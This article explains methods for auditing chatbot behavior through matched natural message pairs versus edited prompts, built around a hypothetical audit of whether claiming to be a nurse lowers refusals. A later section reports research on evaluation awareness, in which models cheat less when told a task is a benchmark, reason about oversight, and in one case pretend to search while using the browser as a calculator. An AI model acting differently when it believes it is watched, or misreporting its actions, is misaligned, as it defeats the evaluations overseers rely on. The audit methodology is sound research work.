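# Auditing model behavior with matched natural inputs instead of edited prompts

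## What paired inputs can show about a model

A behavioral audit tests an AI model by sending it inputs and looking for patterns in the outputs, without studying the model's internal workings. Such tests can show whether a chatbot gives some users worse advice than others, whether a hiring model marks down women, or whether a model trained to be cautious becomes less so when the user claims some authority. These are causal questions, because the auditor wants to know whether one feature of the input changes what the model does.

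A single output cannot show which feature of the input caused it. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a self-described nurse the maximum dose of a sedative. The drug, the phrasing or the claim to be a nurse could each explain the refusal. To test the effect of the claim, the auditor would need to know how the model responds to the same message without it. Audits therefore compare pairs of inputs that differ in the feature under test and, as far as possible, in nothing else.

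Researchers call such a feature a concept, meaning something a person can name, such as the tone of a message or the job its writer claims, rather than a particular word. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) point out that a concept can spread through a whole text. If someone deletes a politician's name from an article, a classifier can probably still tell who the article is about.

### Three ways to compare nurses with everyone else

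In a hypothetical audit, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot and logs the medication questions people send it. Some users say they are nurses. The auditor wants to know whether the model refuses less often when the user claims to be a nurse.

Published audits give some reason to expect a model's answers to vary with who appears to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave language models the same mental-health vignettes in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. On medication questions, the models advised seeing a professional in 58% of their answers to clinicians and over 95% of their answers to caregivers and patients. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found refusal rates for health questions of 15% with a patient's context, 9% with a caregiver's and 5% with a practitioner's.

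The simplest comparison is between all messages in the log from users who claim to be nurses and all the others. Suppose the log has 1,000 messages with the claim and 9,000 without. Of the messages with the claim, 90% are routine dosing questions and 10% concern dangerous quantities, while the other messages are split evenly between the two kinds. Suppose also that the model refuses 5% of routine questions and 40% of dangerous ones, whether or not the user claims to be a nurse. It will then refuse 8.5% of the messages with the claim and 22.5% of those without. This gap of 14 percentage points comes entirely from the different mix of questions, not from the claim.

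The kind of question is a confounder here: a feature that correlates with the concept in natural text and also affects the model's output. Unless the audit controls for it, its effect is counted as part of the concept's effect.

For each nurse message, the auditor can instead look for one from someone who did not claim to be a nurse but asked about the same topic, at about the same length and in the same language. These attributes are the metadata, whether the system logged them or a labeler assigned them afterwards. Both messages are natural inputs, meaning that people wrote them for their own purposes and not for the audit, and together they form a matched natural pair. In the invented log, matching on the kind of question removes the 14-point gap.

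The remaining option is to create an edited pair: the auditor takes one message, adds or removes "I'm a nurse", leaves the rest alone and runs both versions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used this method, placing a fixed opening before a false medical claim: "I read online that" for a layperson, "In my clinical experience as a nurse practitioner, I've found that" for a nurse. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call the general technique counterfactual prompting. It is widely used to measure bias and to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

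Restaurant reviews illustrate the difference between edited and matched pairs. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a collection of reviews for testing explanations of model behavior, gives the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the service from bad to good produces the edited partner, "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives a matched partner, "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." This review has the same labels as the edited review (good food, good service, good ambiance and no mention of noise), but it clearly describes a different meal.

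### The concept effect

All three comparisons are attempts to estimate the concept effect, which is the change in the model's output that changing the concept would cause. This effect can be defined for a single input or for a population of inputs.

Write f(x) for the model's output on text x. In the nurse audit f(x) can be the probability of a refusal, which the auditor estimates by running the same text several times. Let C be the concept, with c its present value and c′ the value the auditor wants to compare. Let u stand for the circumstances behind the text: who was writing, what they needed, what sort of day it was. The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, as Abraham and colleagues define it, is

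ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

The last term is the model's output on the actual text. The term before it is the model's average output on the texts that the same circumstances would have produced if the concept had taken its other value. E denotes this average, which is needed because the same circumstances could produce more than one wording.

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the population version. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced it for image classifiers:

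CaCE(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

The "do" makes the expression causal. Without it, E[ f(X) | C = c′ ] is the average output over texts that happen to have the concept, and a difference between two such averages is the all-against-all comparison that went wrong above. With the "do", someone sets the concept directly and leaves unchanged whatever accompanied it through coincidence or a common cause. Goyal and colleagues illustrate this with street photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Selecting photographs without cars is only observation, so finding out whether a bicycle detector relies on cars requires an intervention, which here means editing the cars out of photographs that had them.

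"Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)" includes a small test case with a known answer. Each image held one bar, and the network had to tell whether it was horizontal or vertical. 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, but the network still learned to ignore color. Repainting a bar did not change the prediction, so the CaCE of color was zero. But TCAV, an explanation method that works from correlations, gave color a score of 1.0.

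Nobody can compute the expectations under "do" for natural text, so an auditor substitutes another text, x̃, for the missing counterfactual. The auditor estimates the individual effect as f(x̃) − f(x) and the average effect as the mean of these differences over many pairs. The substitute may be an edited version of x or a matched natural text. The calculation is the same for both, so any disagreement between the estimates comes from the texts.

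The size of an effect depends on which two values of the concept are compared. *Who's Asking?* also reports that models refused 8% of questions with no role attached. The refusal rate with a practitioner's context was 3 points lower than that, and 10 points lower than the rate with a patient's context. In the nurse audit, "does not claim to be a nurse" covers people who say nothing about themselves, people who say they are patients and people who say they are pharmacists, so the auditor has to choose which group to compare with nurses. In the CEBaB reviews, changing the food from bad to good raised one classifier's rating by 1.90 stars on average, while changing it from bad to unmentioned raised it by 1.00.

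The average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. A claim to be a nurse might make a model more willing to answer dosing questions and more suspicious of questions about obtaining opioids, and the two effects could cancel. Individual effects would show this, but a matched natural pair gives only a rough estimate of any individual effect, since its two texts also differ in many small ways unrelated to nursing. Over many pairs, these differences average out unless they consistently lean one way, in which case they bias the estimate.

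### Total and direct effects

Changing a concept in a text can change other features of the text, called mediators, which in turn affect the model. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) state in *LIBERTy* that confounders must stay fixed, while mediators must be free to vary if the auditor wants the total effect. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it, and holding all mediators fixed leaves only the direct effect.

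Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to an online clinic about a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and a classifier that suggests diagnoses. In their set-up, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so loss of taste is a confounder. Coughing can also make a throat sore, so the sore throat is a mediator. To estimate the cough's direct effect, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms unchanged, and it changed only the sentences about coughing. To estimate the total effect, they told it to keep the loss of taste and consider that a cough could affect the throat. The sore throat also improved in one of the resulting texts but hardly did in the other. Both are reasonable, since a milder cough may or may not spare the throat.

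The nurse audit is harder because the same feature can be a mediator or a confounder. Nurses write things like "PRN" and "q6h", and this vocabulary may make a model more willing to answer. If the concept is *being* a nurse, the vocabulary is a mediator, because people pick it up through nursing. If the concept is the *claim* to be a nurse, most of the vocabulary is a confounder, because the nurse would have used it even without mentioning the job, and the auditor should hold it fixed. The claim also has some mediators. For example, someone who has said they are a nurse may not bother to explain why they need to know the dose.

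Edits usually target the direct effect. Toker and colleagues observe that human annotators and language models both change only as much of the text as they need to alter the concept. The clearest example is adding "I'm a nurse" to a message and changing nothing else. This edit suits an auditor who worries that anybody can type those words to get around a refusal, because it measures the effect of the words themselves. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested something similar with questions about eating disorders and found that a false claim of professional authority made Alibaba's Qwen considerably more compliant, while Google's Gemma mostly kept refusing. An auditor who wants to know how the chatbot serves actual nurses also needs to include the effects of the shorthand and missing explanations in nurses' messages.

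Matched natural pairs hold fixed every variable recorded in the metadata, including mediators, and let everything else vary. For instance, an auditor who matches on length removes any part of the effect that arises because people who give their profession write shorter messages. The choice of metadata therefore partly determines which effect the auditor estimates.

### The missing text

Matching comes from observational research, where researchers cannot assign the treatment. Not all of that field's concerns fully apply to model audits, because an audit differs from an ordinary observational study in two ways that help the auditor.

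In a study of whether a drug prevents strokes, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so the researcher never sees that patient's outcome under the other choice. An auditor, by contrast, can get a model's output for any text, as many times as the budget allows. Goyal and colleagues split the causal path into two stages, from concepts to input and from input to output, and note that the second stage can be inspected directly when the model is fixed. The difficulty is entirely in the first stage. If a nurse mentions the job in a text, for example, no one has the text that the nurse would have written without mentioning it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that the counterfactual input is never seen, even though neural networks are fully observed systems.

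Logged responses may come from several versions of the model, so it is better for the auditor to take only the input texts from the log and run both members of every pair on one version with the same settings.

The other difference is in what "unmeasured" means. In the drug study, a confounder may be missing from every file, as diet or family history often is. In the audit, a user's real job, mood or intentions can reach the model only through the input, so anything that changes the output is somewhere in the text. An unmeasured confounder, here called a hidden feature, is one that is missing from the metadata. The auditor can go back and look for it in the text, which the stroke researcher cannot do. The feature is guaranteed to be in the auditor's text only if the auditor has the complete input, which includes earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's standing instructions, stored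 memories and attached files as well as the last message.

The auditor has to match texts on a summary of their content, in this case the metadata. Matching on the whole text would leave nothing to compare, because two texts that agree in every respect also agree on the concept.

### Matching, overlap and balance

Matching means pairing each input that has the concept with one or more inputs that lack the concept but are otherwise similar. An auditor can match inputs exactly on a list of attributes or approximately, using a numerical measure of similarity. Gat and colleagues use both methods. With either one, the auditor must already know which candidate texts have the concept.

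Overlap means that inputs with and without the concept both occur at every combination of the matched attributes. Without overlap, some inputs have no partner, which Gat and colleagues note can happen under exact matching. In the nurse log, this would happen with questions about running an intensive-care infusion pump, because hardly anyone but a clinician asks them.

Balance is how similar the two matched groups are in everything except the concept being tested. It differs from overlap, which is whether partners exist. An auditor could find a partner for every nurse's message, yet the nurses' group could still have twice as many questions about opioids as the other group.

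Where doubts about hidden features remain, a sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a feature would have to be to explain the result away.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers began using matched texts to study models because counterfactual texts are hard to write. Goyal and colleagues had used a generative model to make altered images, but in *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues judged that doing the same for language was still too hard in most cases, and that manual rewriting was too expensive for large datasets. Instead of editing the text, they changed the model's internal representation of it by training a copy of the language model to "forget" a concept while keeping the likely confounders. Their estimator needed only observational data, but it did not pair natural texts with each other.

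For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write counterfactual versions of 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, each with one aspect changed, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. As a baseline for the explanation methods they were testing, they also used an unedited review with the desired labels in place of the rewrite. This baseline did better than most of those methods.

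Wu and colleagues then named the two kinds of stand-in "human-created" and "metadata-sampled" counterfactuals, and trained explanation models on each. The human edits in CEBaB gave them 19,684 training pairs, and sampling by metadata gave them 74,574 without anyone writing more text. They noted that many real-world datasets already include the labels this sampling requires.

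## What an edit changes besides its target

Edited pairs have advantages of their own, which an auditor gives up by switching to natural texts.

Adding "I'm a nurse" to a logged message leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The drug, the spelling mistakes and the worried tone are identical in both versions, even if nobody recorded or noticed them. With matched natural pairs, each of these features must either be recorded in the metadata or average out over many pairs.

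Edits also work when the log contains no match. If only clinicians ask about infusion pumps, the auditor can still delete the claim to be a nurse from a nurse's question. Because the two versions share nearly all their text, the difference between their outputs estimates the claim's effect on that one message much more precisely than a matched pair would.

Editing can also separate features that go together in ordinary text. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a language model's internal representation. The probes predicted grammatical gender in Spanish sentences with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers added copies of the sentences with the gender switched, accuracy fell to about 60%, close to chance. The probes had apparently relied on other features that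 accompany gender in natural sentences.

All these advantages depend on the edit changing the concept and nothing else that affects the model.

### Every edit is also a rewording

Yang and colleagues dispute that assumption. They point out that a language model receives only text, so a researcher has to change words to change a patient's gender. There are several ways to do this, such as switching the pronouns or replacing "male" with "female" in a line of patient details. Earlier experiments found that a change in wording can change a model's response even when the meaning stays the same. So when an answer changes after an edit, the cause may be the new gender, the words used to express it, or both.

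They therefore call every such edit a compound treatment, meaning that it bundles the variable of interest with something else. Causal inference normally assumes that the way a treatment is applied makes no difference, a condition known as treatment variation irrelevance. If the condition fails, the treatment has no single effect. Losing ten kilos, for example, affects health differently depending on whether it happens through exercise, surgery or illness.

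In the nurse audit, "I'm a nurse", "RN here" and "I've worked in intensive care for ten years" all make roughly the same claim, but the model may refuse messages at a different rate with each phrase. An auditor who tests only the first phrase measures the effect of that wording, which may differ from the effect of the claim in general.

Yang and colleagues accept that an edit is well defined as a change of words. Knowing the effect of adding one particular claim to be a nurse is enough for an auditor who worries that people will type those exact words to get around a refusal. The difficulty arises when the auditor draws conclusions about claims to be a nurse in general.

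The literature on causal inference offers three responses. A researcher can define the intervention so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, try many versions and check that the effect holds, or estimate an average over versions. In the nurse audit, a researcher can write ten versions of the claim to be a nurse in a few minutes. Adding the same phrase to 1,000 messages gives 1,000 pairs but tests only one wording.

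Natural inputs have an advantage here because the nurses in the log each mentioned their job in their own way. An average over their messages therefore gives more weight to more common phrasings.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging that compares the effect of an edit with the effect of a paraphrase, which also changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. If the paraphrase affects the model just as much, the edit's effect is no evidence that the model is sensitive to the concept.

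The procedure starts with an original prompt p and its edited version p′. The researchers count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the edit inserted, deleted or replaced, and divide by the number of tokens in the original. They then have another language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original into a third prompt, p″, changing about the same share of its tokens. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts, with feedback after each, to come within half a percentage point of that share. If no attempt succeeds, the researchers normally use the closest one that does not exceed it.

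The paraphrase used for comparison has to change as much of the text as the edit does, because models react more to larger rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, judged whether patients could manage their condition at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%. Comparing a large edit with a small paraphrase would therefore make the concept seem to matter even if it had no effect.

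Next, the researchers run the model under test on all three prompts and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They measure how far apart two sets of probabilities P and Q are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)], summed over the possible answers k. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. For each prompt i, the researchers subtract the divergence that the paraphrase caused from the divergence that the edit caused:

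Δᵢ = JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

In this formula, each prompt stands for the model's answer probabilities on it. Suppose the chatbot refuses a dosing question with probability 0.30, the same question plus the claim with probability 0.20, and a paraphrase with probability 0.26. The divergence from the original question is 0.0097 for the edit and 0.0014 for the paraphrase, so Δ is about 0.008. A one-sided paired t-test over all the prompts shows whether the average Δ is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing helps because the model is so close to the boundary between answering and refusing some questions that almost any change in wording can switch its response. On those questions, both the edit and the paraphrase shift the model's answer probabilities, and the subtraction removes the shift they share.

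Yang and colleagues checked that the test could detect a known effect. They swapped the gender terms in clinical vignettes and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, far more often than after a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answer, as expected.

The method is less practical for auditing commercial chatbots because it needs the model's answer probabilities, which companies often do not provide. These probabilities are also not very meaningful for long free-form answers. An auditor can instead run every prompt many times and count refusals, but this costs more.

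### How much of the reported bias was left

The first test used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Yang and colleagues selected 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. A small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a single sentence. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% rate alone does not show that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven.

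A larger version of DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. Its answers flipped in 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, a significant difference (p = 0.038). Subtracting the paraphrase rate leaves a gender effect of 1.4 percentage points in this model, about a fifth of the raw flip rate.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 clinical vignettes whose creators had reported that language models were sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. The four edits swapped gender terms, removed them, made the patient sound uncertain, or added colorful language such as exclamations. Yang and colleagues tested each edit on two Llama models, using three questions about treatment and five statistical measures, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colorful language in the smaller model.

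That count overstates the evidence that there is no bias. The 120 tests are not independent, because they apply five measures to the same answers, and some of the measures had little chance of detecting anything. On one question the smaller model's answer was yes in 99 of 100 cases, so there were almost no changes of answer to count. The dataset is also small. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means only that they could not distinguish the effect of the edit from that of a paraphrase.

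Still, their results show that auditors can't just rerun the same prompt and see whether the edit changes the answers more than random sampling does, although many would try this easier check first. In MedPerturb, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model passed this check, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with a paraphrase.

Bias did survive in another dataset, Bias-in-Bios, which contains short professional biographies. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 of these, balanced between male and female professors and nurses, and had them choose between the two professions. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. Very few answers changed, because the models usually gave one profession such high odds that a shift of this size didn't reverse the choice. In the 32B model, the share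 of answers that flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher with gender swaps than with paraphrases.

The researchers found this bias with a regression that accounts for direction. Flip rates and divergences measure only how much the answers change, which can hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose the chatbot refuses 30% of medication questions. Claiming to be a nurse changes its response to 15% of all the questions, always from a refusal to an answer. A paraphrase also changes 15% of the responses, half in each direction. The two flip rates are equal, but only the claim changes the refusal rate, cutting it from 30% to 15%.

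The concept effect is a signed quantity, so the signed comparison should come first in the nurse audit. To use it, the auditor codes adding the claim as +1 and removing it as −1, and fits

f(edited text) − f(original text) = β · (+1 or −1) + error

where β is the average change in refusals that comes with adding the claim. The paraphrases then show how large a β can arise from rewording alone. The MedQA comparison has no such direction, since there is no obvious order among four diagnoses. It leaves open whether women systematically get different diagnoses from men, even if the total number of changes is the same as for a paraphrase.

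### Traces of the rewriter

A paraphrase used as a reference can also change the meaning slightly. In one published example from MedPerturb, the paraphrase changed one word, as the procedure required, but it turned a patient's "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might take a little more seriously. If paraphrases change the meaning like this, they cause larger reactions than pure rewording would, which makes real effects of the concept harder to detect.

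A rewriter can also push all its texts in the same direction. Yang and colleagues repeated the Q-Pain study, which had found that the old model GPT-2 Large denied pain treatment more often to some racial groups. Five of 28 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But paraphrasing alone significantly shifted the average probability of denying treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons, after the same correction.

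In any audit where a language model writes the edits, the model may change more than the auditor asked for. Suppose an auditor has one add a claim that the user is a nurse to hastily typed questions, and it also corrects the spelling. The chatbot refuses 30% of the original messages, 25% of those with only the spelling corrected, and 20% of those with both changes. Comparing the fully edited messages with the originals shows a drop in refusals of 10 percentage points, but half of that drop comes from the spelling corrections.

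RATE, a method for studying reward models (models that score an AI's answers during training), deals with this by comparing two rewrites and leaving out the original. The first rewrite changes the concept, and the second rewrites the first to change it back. In the nurse example, both rewrites have tidy spelling, and the estimate is the correct 5 points.

This works only as far as the rewriter leaves the same traces in both directions. A text rewritten twice may be more polished than one rewritten once. The estimate also describes how the chatbot reacts to tidy messages, which may differ from how it reacts to the messages people really send.

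### Text that nobody would write

Edited prompts can also be unrepresentative as a group. Many audits use templates, where the researcher fills a gap with different words, as in "I'm a ___. What is the maximum dose of morphine?" Amini and colleagues grant that templates give researchers excellent control and can lead to insights that natural data would not. But a template contains only the few kinds of sentence its author thought of. They argue that the resulting estimates are biased, because changing a word may have a different effect in those sentences than in the language people use.

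They edited real sentences instead. Their program analyzes the grammar of a Spanish sentence, changes the gender or number of a noun, and adjusts the words that have to agree with it. "El programador talentoso" becomes "La programadora talentosa", with a new article and adjective ending. They call the results naturalistic counterfactuals, but for an audit these are still edited pairs, since nobody wrote the second sentence for a purpose of their own.

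Some edited sentences are very strange. For example, "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". Amini and colleagues accept this because the sentence is still grammatical and they wanted to isolate grammatical gender from everything that usually comes with it. But the sentence is a problem for an auditor who wants to predict how a model treats its users, because the model may be reacting to the oddity, and no real user will cause that reaction.

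In the nurse audit, adding "I'm a nurse" to a message that says "the doctor gave mum these pills and I don't know what 'twice daily' means" creates a claim that is hard to believe. A model that ignores the claim here might well accept it in a plausible message. Deleting the claim from a question full of clinical shorthand still leaves what looks like a nurse's question, so the model may treat both versions alike. The averages for added and deleted claims can therefore differ, and it is worth reporting them separately.

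A language model can produce more coherent edits by rewriting the whole text. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, proposed a method of this kind called CausalDANN. One of their questions was whether more anger in a text changes how people judge its writer, using posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They prompted a language model to make posts angrier and leave everything else as it was. If g is this transformation and Y(W) is the judgment that a text W receives, the quantity they estimate is

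average of [ Y(g(W)) − Y(W) ]

This is the effect of the transformation, which equals the effect of anger only if the language model changed only the anger. Guo and colleagues recommend checking this for each transformation, for example with human annotators. Their definition suits an audit well because under it the auditor must report what was done to the text ("we had a language model rewrite the message as a nurse would have written it") before claiming anything about the concept.

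Most of CausalDANN deals with the lack of judgments on rewritten posts, a problem that model audits don't have. Guo and colleagues have to predict those judgments with a classifier trained on the original posts. Because rewritten posts may look different enough to mislead it, the researchers train its text encoder against a second classifier until the second one can't distinguish rewritten posts from originals by their encodings. An auditor can run the chatbot on the rewritten message and observe its behavior directly. But the chatbot has had no such training, and if it can distinguish rewritten messages from real ones, its behavior may depend on that too.

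Guo and colleagues also allow a transformation that involves no rewriting. To study how positive reviews affect sales, they suggest sampling five-star reviews for one group and one- or two-star reviews for the other, while controlling for the type of product. This comparison of matched natural texts avoids impossible sentences because people wrote all the reviews, but the two groups can differ in more than sentiment.

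### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also change its behavior because it takes a prompt for a test. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

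These figures should be compared with ordinary use, as researchers at OpenAI have done. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have another model write the next reply. They use this method, which they call deployment simulation, mainly to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release.

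They compared GPT-5.2's behavior in real conversations with its behavior in traditional evaluations, which included coding tasks, exam questions and tests for deception:

| What the researchers measured | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the exchange as an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
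| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

However, models sometimes suspect that real messages are tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the open model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in its reasoning that somebody might be evaluating it. It did so for 9.5% of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The rate was 14% for HarmBench and 7.5% for StrongREJECT, which are both sets of harmful requests, and 0.5% for AgentHarm, which tests harmful actions by agents. WildChat's users were anonymous, and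 many of them were trying to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, so part of the collection resembles a safety test.

A model's unprompted remarks are also a poor guide to what it has recognized. Donnelly and colleagues cite an AISI comparison of two Claude models in which the newer model identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, and the older one 12.5%. But the newer model raised the subject on its own in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

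None of this shows that models recognize *edited* prompts more often than natural ones. Williams and colleagues compared complete evaluations with real traffic, and Donnelly and colleagues compared benchmarks with WildChat. Neither experiment compared a real message with a copy that had one phrase changed. Such a copy keeps the typos, digressions and earlier conversation, and has none of the exam formatting that made the evaluations recognizable. The results are therefore only weak evidence against small edits to logged messages, though they are a good reason to distrust templates, which look much more like benchmark questions.

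An auditor could easily run the missing comparison by giving the same classifier the original messages, the edited ones and paraphrases of the same length, then measuring how often it labels each type as an evaluation. Comparing the edited messages with the paraphrases would show whether any difference comes from the concept or just from the rewriting.

### When recognition distorts a comparison

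A model's recognition that it is being evaluated matters to an audit only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models acting as agents responded to warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognized a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one, and naming the correct purpose had the opposite effect from naming a wrong one.

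A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The prompts were also an edited pair, so any added line might have had the same effect. But the same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1), which makes a general reaction to extra text less likely. This result may also be compatible with the earlier one, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints to the model what the test is for.

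For the nurse audit, this suggests that it matters less if the model vaguely suspects a test than if it correctly guesses what the auditor wants to know. A template that changes only the user's job across hundreds of otherwise identical questions does not reveal its purpose as long as the model sees each question separately. A bare "I'm a nurse" before a question about lethal doses might reveal the purpose, because safety tests use prompts like that.

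If the model is equally likely to treat both versions as tests, part of the distortion cancels when the auditor subtracts one output from the other, but it does not cancel if only the edited version looks suspicious. Suppose the model refuses 20% of the messages it treats as real and all of those it treats as tests, and that claiming to be a nurse has no direct effect on refusals. If it treats 10% of the originals and 30% of the edited messages as tests, it will refuse 28% of the originals and 44% of the edited messages. The auditor would then report that claiming to be a nurse makes refusals much more common, when the claim only makes the message look more like a test.

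Natural messages reduce this risk, and deployment simulation gives some evidence that results from such messages carry over to real use. When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half between one GPT-5 model and the next, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. For the types of prohibited content where they could compare their method with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, their predictions were right in 92% of cases, against 54% for the prompts. Some of their errors were large. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2.

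Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, not from using older conversations. An auditor who reruns logged messages should therefore reproduce the product's tools and settings as closely as possible. Auditors outside the company can start from WildChat, though predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

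Deployment simulation alone shows how often a behavior occurs but not why, so it cannot replace the comparison between nurses and other users. It can still improve an edit. The auditor keeps a real conversation intact up to the user's last message, changes only the claim in that message, and lets the model reply with its usual instructions and tools.

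## How matched pairs are built from natural inputs

Matching leaves real messages unedited, so the auditor must choose which ones to compare. The auditor labels every message for the concept, decides which other attributes paired messages must share, defines how to measure their similarity, pairs them and drops any without a match. After matching, the auditor runs the model on both messages in each pair and averages the differences.

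Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, treats all the work of building the pairs as part of a study's design, and advises researchers to complete it without looking at any outcomes. Otherwise they could keep rematching until they got the result they wanted. This rule is easy to follow in a model audit because the auditor can finalize the list of pairs before sending the model any messages. The auditor can then use the same list for any number of models.

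### Where the messages come from

An auditor outside the company usually has to start from a public chat log such as WildChat. To collect it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Their release had about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, and an extended version runs to July 2025. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), each conversation in the extended version comes with the model, the time, the number of turns, the detected language, moderation results, the country and state, and a hashed IP address (a code that stands in for the real one). These fields don't include what a message is about or who its writer claims to be, so the auditor has to add those labels.

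WildChat is an awkward source for the nurse audit. In a sample of its English conversations, Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% as writing help or creative writing and only 6.3% as requests for facts, so "I'm a nurse" may well be a line from a story. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate the collection, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that its collection method may attract people with sensitive or disallowed requests.

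The standard public version also leaves out conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, which auditors of refusals need most. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied for access to both the full version and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a public demo where people try different models. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or user identifiers, and its license forbids redistributing the text.

Privacy measures can change the messages. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, although *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that some personal information remains. If nurses name their workplaces more often than other users, their messages will contain more redactions, and the model under audit may react to the redactions. WildChat marks redacted conversations, so an auditor can match on whether a conversation was redacted.

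A developer's own traffic is the best source for auditing its product, but outsiders rarely get to see it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyzed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be released, so it repeated the analyses on WildChat. One possible compromise is to follow Kireyev's release, which contains labels, moderation scores, numerical summaries of the prompts, and codes for finding each conversation in the original dataset, but no raw text. A company could publish its matched pairs in this form and let an approved auditor check the messages on company premises.

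Forum posts are easier to get, and many are about medication. But people write them for other people to read, so a model may respond differently to messages written for a chatbot.

### Labeling the concept

In the nurse audit, the auditor might sort messages by whether the user claims to be a nurse, another clinician, a patient or a caregiver, or says nothing about themselves. A language model can do this cheaply. Kireyev paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a small OpenAI model judge whether the chatbot had refused, and at that rate a million labels would cost about $300. Gat and colleagues found that ChatGPT's concept labels worked about as well as human ones for training their matching method.

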